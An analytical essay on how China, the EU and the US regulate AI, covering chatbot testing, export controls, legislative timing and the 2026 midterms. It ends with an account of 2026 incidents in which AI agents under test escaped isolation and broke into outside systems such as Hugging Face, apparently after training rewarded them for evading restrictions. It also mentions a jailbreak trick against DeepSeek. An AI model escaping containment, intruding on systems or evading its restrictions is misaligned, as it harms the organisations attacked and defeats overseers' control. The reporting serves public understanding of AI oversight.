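A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to register it first. The 2022 rule requires the company to file its algorithm with the CAC, and a generative service that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The company tests its training data and the model's answers itself or hires someone to do so. Provincial officials check the results and run their own tests before they send the file to Beijing.

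The main test consists of thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and a model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of them (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document that listed 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". It required companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and testers had to draw at least 1,000 of them for each assessment. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it was not supposed to answer.

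The model also had to answer at least 95 per cent of a set of acceptable questions, some about China's political system and history, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse political questions. Developers had to reject any source of training data with more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful material. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

These tests are strict by any country's standards. According to Sheehan, some companies waited months for permission, and others switched from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. The first group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public at the end of August 2023. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

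Under a 90 per cent pass mark, a model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if a bad answer is a clumsy remark about history, since censors can delete the conversation if it spreads. It would be a poor standard for instructions on making a pathogen, because someone can keep asking until the model gives one usable answer.

### What companies won in 2023

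The generative AI draft of April 2023 was much stricter than the final rule. It required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could promise, since language models sometimes invent facts. It required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. It set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000.

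After comments from companies and scholars, the CAC replaced the guarantees with a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy and data quality. It also dropped the three-month deadline and referred to existing laws instead of setting separate fines. *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mark, 2023) noted the final version's "more supportive tone" and its pledge to encourage innovation. Chambers' *A Quick Glance at China's First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* argued that the final version added few substantial duties to those in the two earlier rules on algorithms and deep synthesis.

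The final rule's most important concession was to exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without registering or testing it.

The rules for human-like AI services changed in a similar but smaller way. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered products that interact emotionally with people. The final text, as translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers only products that do so continuously. An ordinary assistant with a friendly manner is therefore less likely to fall under it.

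The 2023 changes corrected errors quickly, in three months, and removed several requirements that were impossible to meet. But the people who could point out the errors were mostly those who had to obey the rule. Companies and professors meet regularly with the CAC. Users harmed by a chatbot have no lobby, and if they complain too loudly online, the same agency can delete their posts.

### Penalties

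China's AI rules carry small fines. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms sets a maximum of 100,000 yuan, which is negligible for a large technology company. Broader laws allow much larger fines, up to 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches under the amended Cybersecurity Law. The CAC's main power is to refuse or suspend permission to operate, so no company can sell a chatbot in China for long without its approval.

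The CAC reported that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content. In April 2026 it began another nationwide campaign, whose targets included services that had not registered or did not label AI-generated content. In June it opened a public platform for complaints. Regulators were still looking for unregistered services nearly three years after the generative AI rule took effect, which suggests that many operators had ignored it.

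The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* adds that local regulators have acted against unregistered services and that the market regulator publicised five unfair competition cases in February 2026, including action against people who had built fake websites of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Such cases protect both consumers and DeepSeek, but they don't show how the government would treat DeepSeek if it broke a safety rule. The CAC publishes enforcement totals more often than reasoned decisions about large companies.

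Private lawsuits provide some enforcement independent of the CAC. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that an AI platform can be liable when it profits from copyright infringement and does too little to prevent it. The Beijing Internet Court ruled against an AI companion app that had used a person's name and likeness without consent.

### Which dangers the rules cover

Sheehan writes that the early rules were mainly meant to stop AI from disrupting censorship, and that over the past two years the government has also turned to labels, psychological harm and job losses. In 2023, Drexel and Kelley objected that China's AI legislation largely serves to control companies and information. These changes make that objection weaker now than it was then. The rule on companion chatbots, for example, protects people from a harm unrelated to criticism of the party, though its stated aims also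 include national security (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

Researchers who worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are mostly concerned with two other dangers. A model might help people build weapons or attack computer systems, or it might act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop, known as loss of control. China names both dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a legally non-binding document that TC260 issued in September 2024 and updated to version 2.0 a year later. Version 2.0 covers the spread of knowledge for making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in more detail, and recommends ways for people to halt a system in an emergency.

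In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes this was his first known mention of the risk from AI. She is cautious about what he meant, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. She expects them to take more interest now, but says China still imposes only modest requirements on the models.

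The binding rule that comes closest to addressing these dangers concerns ethics reviews. It took effect on 2 April 2026, according to the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. Organisations must set up internal ethics committees. Some projects, including highly autonomous AI in settings where a failure could endanger safety, may also need a review by outside experts. The rule partly fills the gap left by the research exemption, but in most cases organisations review their own projects.

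Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, mainly represents China abroad and does not itself test frontier models. Some of its member institutions do run tests, for instance on whether a model will advise users on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and his co-authors say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

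Chinese developers score poorly in outside safety assessments. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all received grades in the D range, but so did xAI and Meta, which are based in a country with elections and a free press. The grades also depend on factors such as published safety policies and whistleblower protection, which matter less for Chinese companies because the state, rather than the company, sets the rules.

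In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The centre belongs to a rival government and chose both the trick and the comparison, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. But the gap is very large, and it fits China's rules. Developers' permission to operate depends on their models' answers about subversion, so they will work hardest on those.

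The opposite view also has some support. *Chinese AI* is an interview by The Cognitive Revolution with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI. Its introduction rates China's required pre-release testing as stronger than anything American law demands and roughly equal to what the leading American companies do voluntarily. Both assessments can be right, because the Chinese tests are compulsory but mostly measure something else.

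### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. This was the first time China had proposed to regulate AI models by their size and ability. A licence would be necessary for the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions, as ChinaTalk (2026) explains:

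- its training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model is known to have reached the first threshold, which also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, because American export controls have left Chinese laboratories short of chips. Four models exceed the second threshold, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A laboratory could deliberately keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters, but it cannot control its place in a ranking, and the draft does not specify which ranking counts.

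The draft would ban some exports outright. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance agents (AI programs that act on their own) for use in those settings. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on the state's "core data". Exporting models trained on "important data", a less restricted category, would require a licence unless that data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the company meets further safety conditions, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

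The ministry's stated reasons include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These reasons explain the ban on attack software better than the rest of the list. Wide use makes a model commercially valuable without making it dangerous, and ChinaTalk considers the controls on leading models and chip designs mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The draft also covers changes in who controls a company. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, Beijing could block such a deal by refusing a licence.

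The exemptions are wide. Foreign customers could still use the restricted models through apps and websites, and technology already in the public domain would stay unrestricted. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines, so the public-domain exemption gives them a reason to publish large models before the controls take effect. The controls would not apply to a dangerous model that stays in China.

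Consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. But one part took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register exports of any technology on the draft list before making them, including deals already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI company, had completed a registration by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites a social media account affiliated with state television.

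Companies also changed their products before the text was final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to attack computer systems, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Product changes within a month of a draft are strong evidence of decisiveness, but the draft was not the only pressure on companies. Z.ai had already carried out security reviews before releasing a model in August, hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and American companies had been restricting their most capable models for months without a law requiring it.

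### The four intervals

Nobody can date the beginning of most of these dangers, so the table starts from the event that made each one public.

| Danger and starting point | Insiders knew | Public told | Government acted | Rule revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that endanger couriers, from the *Renwu* article of September 2020 | Before the article | At the start | 18 months (rule in force) | No revision |
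| Chatbots, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Before release | At the start | 8 months (rule in force) | Testing standard after 3 years |
| Companion chatbots, from the Florida lawsuit of October 2024 | Date unknown | At the start, in the United States | 21 months (rule in force) | Too early |
| Loss of control and weapons, from the framework of September 2024 | Before the framework | At the start, in general terms | 19 months (ethics reviews, for some uses). 25 months (draft export controls) | Too early |

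China's government took eight months to regulate chatbots, but more than two years after it named weapons knowledge and loss of control as risks, it has no binding test for either. The same few veto players were involved in both cases, so the difference must lie in motive more than ability. ChatGPT immediately threatened the party's control of information, whereas nobody in China has yet suffered a visible disaster from a model that escaped control, and strict rules on frontier research might slow the country's companies.

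### Did the rules cost China anything?

American opponents of AI regulation often say that it would let China win. President Donald Trump gave this reason in May 2026 when he cancelled the signing of an order on testing new models. In June he signed a slimmer version that made the tests voluntary. Sheehan replies that for four years China has had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. The best Chinese models were far behind when the generative AI rule took effect in 2023. By early 2025, DeepSeek's success had wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology shares.

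He gives most of the credit for this to China's researchers and large technology companies, not to regulation, and thinks that American companies have since regained some of their lead because they have more money and computing power. But he believes that China's way of regulating did less damage than a single large law might have. Regulators issued narrow rules, reused the tools from each in the next, and left details to technical standards that companies helped to write. In 2022 CAC officials had a crude understanding of algorithms. After years of meetings with developers they understood them much better, and enforcement became more reasonable.

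The argument has a gap because the rule applied to releasing a chatbot to the Chinese public and exempted research, so DeepSeek could train its models without permission. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a country that limited training itself, or required tests for dangerous abilities before a laboratory could use a model internally. But it is relevant to the order that Trump weakened, which concerned testing shortly before release and required far less than the Chinese rules do.

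Nobody can know how well China would have done without the rules, either. Some of the companies that gave up generative AI in 2023 might have built good models. Part of the catching up may also have come from imitation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models, and a follower can grow quickly under rules that would slow a leader. The flexibility that Sheehan admires depends on officials who can relax a requirement when the leadership wants growth. An American agency has to follow its statute and defend its decisions in court, which makes it slower to adapt but also makes its rules harder for a favoured company to escape.

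Chinese companies built models that compete with the best American ones despite heavy rules on what chatbots say, so this history does not support the claim that any regulation means defeat.

### What Chinese experts fear

Some Chinese scientists worry about catastrophic AI risks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses three who have spoken out on safety, including Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who head state-backed AI laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. It calls some foreigners' assumption that nobody in China worries about such risks "quite silly". Chinese scientists also signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

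Experts who write China's technical standards worry, among other things, that terrorists could misuse models with published weights, a Chinese speciality, and that models could help novices create biological weapons, according to Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*. American researchers express much the same fears. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and formerly of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

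The China AI Safety and Development Association includes a former vice minister of foreign affairs and an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and his co-authors think the group may be shaping the leadership's views, but they also suspect that the government backs it mainly to improve China's standing abroad.

Public pressure is weaker. A KPMG survey of 47 countries, cited by Lawfare, found that 69 per cent of Chinese respondents and 35 per cent of Americans saw more benefit than risk in AI, nearly the same gap as in the Ipsos survey. Chinese officials who want stricter rules for frontier models must therefore persuade their superiors without much help from the public. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their scores in its tests, so a Chinese journalist cannot report which chatbots barely passed.

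## AI rules in the European Union and the United States

Chinese companies negotiated the terms of the chatbot rule with officials who all answer to the same leaders. In the European Union and the United States, a proposal goes through legislatures, national or state governments and sometimes a president, and most of them can block it. The European Union passed a general AI law and then postponed its largest part. The United States has no such law, and most of its binding AI rules come from the states.

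### The AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021, four months before China's first draft rule on algorithms. The draft sorted AI by use and proposed banning a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. Companies selling systems for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, would have to check their data, keep records and make sure a person could overrule the system.

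This scheme did not fit models that have no specific intended use. The gap became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the member states were settling their version of the text. The European Parliament added duties for such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for voluntary codes instead, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators agreed on binding duties in December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

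Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese training runs exceed this threshold, which is a tenth of the one in China's draft export controls. A Chinese laboratory that offers such a model in Europe therefore has safety duties there that its own government does not impose.

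The EU's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of these models until 2 August 2026. It can now fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for both regulating these models and promoting European AI.

### Correction or capture?

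The high-risk duties depend on technical standards that set out how a company can show, for example, that its training data are good enough. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the duties. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). The member states approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to apply.

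The EU's compliance deadline for stand-alone AI systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

Officials present the delay as a correction. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports that they say it changes only the timing, and that it was needed because companies lacked the guidance and technical tools to comply. Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, writes that most people thought it unworkable to apply the duties before the standards were final.

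Critics see the deal as a victory for lobbyists. Shortly before it, the heads of ASML, Airbus, SAP, Siemens and other companies publicly warned that regulation was making Europe lose the AI race, and the United States was also pressing the EU over its technology laws. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that digital-rights groups think the wider rollback of EU rules goes too far, while industry finds it too slow. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act asked too much of companies from the start. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus only postponed those demands.

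Some details of the Omnibus support the officials. Legislators did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, although American developers disliked those duties. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual deepfakes in what Caroli describes as millions of cases. Parliament and the member states responded by adding a ban on AI tools that make such images, which the Commission had not proposed and which applies from December 2026. The EU's response took about a year, roughly as long as China took to turn its draft on deepfakes into a rule.

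Other details support the critics. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators instead fixed the start at those dates, so companies will have the whole delay even if the standards are ready early. They also weakened a duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use, even though that duty did not depend on technical standards.

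The delay corrected a planning mistake in the 2024 law, which had set a deadline that depended on unfinished work. But it gave companies more time than correcting the mistake required. The delay harms the job applicants and borrowers whom these systems assess, many of whom do not know that a machine is involved. A second postponement in 2027 would make regulatory capture the better explanation for the delays.

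### Orders and an accord in Washington

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report their safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, the order needed only a president's signature, but unlike the renunciation, it was not followed by a treaty or law that made it harder to undo.

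The order that Trump cancelled in May 2026, hours before the signing ceremony, would have given the government 90 days to test powerful new models before release. The voluntary programme in the order he signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to Sheehan. That may be enough to find out whether a model can break into computer systems, but it leaves a company little time to fix what the testers find.

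On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. No court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it morally binding.

Donald Trump remained opposed to international rules. On 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States rejected "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, but conceded that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi Jinping, the host, called for the two powers to work together to keep AI under human control (Ámbito's *Desde China, Donald Trump rechazó regular la IA*).

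Xi's speeches are more cautious, but China still has no binding test for loss of control. He also gives up little by taking this position while American models are ahead, because international limits on the most capable models would restrict American companies first. The two governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and were due to discuss the details in Shenzhen.

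### California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI by Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to hire outside auditors, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after heavy lobbying by technology companies. He argued that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics for advice, and on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

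California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who report dangers. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. China's chatbot rule exempts such models, and the EU's AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a small sum for the companies the law covers.

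New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has focused on existing harms. In 2025 it banned companies from offering therapy by chatbot, and since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

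Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and, like the EU, changed the rules before they applied. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, contends that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

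### Speed from draft to force

The table shows the number of months from the first public draft of a rule to its entry into force. It omits presidential orders, which usually have no public draft and take effect at once.

| Rule | First draft | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| China: human-like services | December 2025 | July 2026 | Over 6 |
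| EU: Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 |
| China: deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| US Congress: Take It Down Act (intimate images) | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 |
| California: SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 (23 from the vetoed bill) |
| New York: RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois: AI in employment | February 2023 | January 2026 | 34 |
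| China: Cybersecurity Law amendment | September 2022 | January 2026 | 39 |
| EU: AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 (high-risk duties: 79) |

China's agencies make rules the fastest, but its legislature took as long to amend one law as the European Union took to pass the AI Act. Much of the difference in speed between China and Europe therefore comes from comparing narrow agency rules with broad laws passed by parliaments. The rules that democracies make quickly are also narrow. For example, the US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

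The AI Act covers almost every industry in 27 countries, while the Chinese rule on human-like services covers one kind of product. *Tackling regulatory gaps in AI* (Kramer, 2026) argues that a broad law may be too rigid and slow for a technology that changes quickly, but separate rules from separate agencies can conflict and leave companies unsure what is legal.

A rule can also be in force but restrict little. The AI Act exempts military uses and gives general-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 two more years to comply. The counts also leave out enforcement. China had been removing unregistered chatbots for years before the Commission could fine a model's developer. Published drafts aren't a uniform starting point either, because Chinese officials do much of their bargaining before they publish, and the Commission had consulted the public on AI for more than a year before publishing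 its draft.

To compare these rules with China's chatbot rule, the four intervals can start from ChatGPT's release. The first two intervals are the same for all three governments. China's rule began to bind companies 8 months after the release, Biden's order after about 11 months, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models after 32. The first major revision came after 26 months in the United States, when Trump revoked the order, and after about three years in China, with the new testing standard. The EU has postponed other parts of its Act but has not yet revised its main duties for general-purpose models.

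### Voters and the midterms

If elections make governments correct errors, American AI policy should have moved towards what voters want. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred speed with fewer rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

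Congress has done little in response to this opinion. It passed the Take It Down Act, which protects sympathetic victims and had few opponents. House members released a bipartisan draft on AI in June 2026, but it would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply only to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. Neither chamber has passed it. In September, McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that the process might not be quick (McDaniel 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

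The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure alone does not establish that AI decided the election.

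Other polls make that unlikely. CBS News (2026) found that the vote was a referendum on Trump, with the economy and the cost of living hurting his party. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 80,000 voters in an Associated Press poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. A voter can call several issues major factors, and Democrats would probably have gained seats anyway.

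The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run the models. Big majorities opposed having one in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and 43 cities voted to restrict them. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that these measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot, and that 21 of them were in Ohio. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bill or the noise rather than a model escaping control. Popper expected voters to judge harm they had already felt, and a data centre being built nearby fits that better than a future catastrophe.

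Campaign spending on AI regulation has had mixed results. Public First, a group that supports stricter rules and gets part of its funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races. Its win rate was higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and he lost his June primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

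Elections influenced some politicians even where the results decided nothing about AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he still came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI law. This is evidence that voters can influence AI politics through elections, but so far they have changed who sits in Congress and what candidates promise, not federal law.

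### Why Congress stalls and states don't

Opponents can stop a bill at any one of three points. Most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on the seats called so far means 11 Republican senators (67 − 56) and 31 House Republicans (290 − 259). A committee chair can also hold up a bill, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming chairs were resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

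The same obstacles have also blocked a rule that would have made regulation harder. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which would have suspended the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. Vetoes preserve the status quo, so they are most dangerous when there are no rules and the technology is changing quickly.

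State legislatures partly make up for this, because each can act without waiting for the others and one party often controls a whole state government. They considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A few state laws can affect the whole country, because the largest developers sell the same models everywhere. For example, people in Texas can read a safety plan that California requires a company to publish.

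Matt Schruers, who heads that industry group, argues that conflicting state definitions and duties burden small companies most, and that some may withdraw from strict states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes his debate with Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who wants states to keep experimenting and objected to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Schruers's objection is stronger for rules on hiring or chatbots, which affect many small firms, than for the frontier laws, which apply to a few very large ones.

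Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override weaker state laws but allow stricter ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and the bill could lose its Republican sponsor when it needs Republican votes.

The federal government has tried to restrain the states without a new law. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. States also have no equivalent of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models for them. They can require a company to publish its own account of a model's dangers, but they have little means of checking it.

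## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

American states can make AI companies report publicly on their models' dangers, but in 2026 the companies did not know all of those dangers. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing models. Nobody died and the known damage was small, but these were among the first public cases of leading developers losing control of their own systems. The developers were based in a country with a free press and an election due that November, so if the error-correction claim applies to AI, the public should have learned of the incidents quickly and someone should have changed course.

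| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | Who made it public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | First signs about 26 May; the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the source; OpenAI on 21 July | Outside investigation, pauses in training, Senate hearing, lawsuits |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | Task force, parliamentary hearing |
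| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | After a review of old tests | Anthropic, 30 July | Pause in some tests and training |
| Meta | During tests before a release | Before its own statement | Meta, by late August | Delay of a model over safety concerns |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Before it confirmed the case | The press, by September | Google's confirmation |

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

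OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. For these tests, it had placed the models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and switched off some of their safeguards. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, starts well before the breach. Around 26 May, agents got onto the internet during training, and a team at the company noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, repaired it and let the tests resume two days later.

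From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran their own programs on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that the company had told the police. It did not know whose system was responsible.

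OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another internal alarm, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, eight weeks after its team had first seen agents on the internet.

The victim was therefore the first to tell the public, although people at OpenAI had already seen the danger. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the earlier activity meant. Much the same happened to Bert Dunn's memo about the reactor valve. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

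OpenAI probably could not have concealed the source of the attack. When the two companies compared their findings, Hugging Face's own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face might well have traced the attack by itself. But OpenAI also published facts that no outsider could have found. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, which may have taught them to do it.

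Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct the attack in hours, a task that would usually take days.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI gave little detail at first. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded more, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July. The company then promised a technical report. It also invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour.

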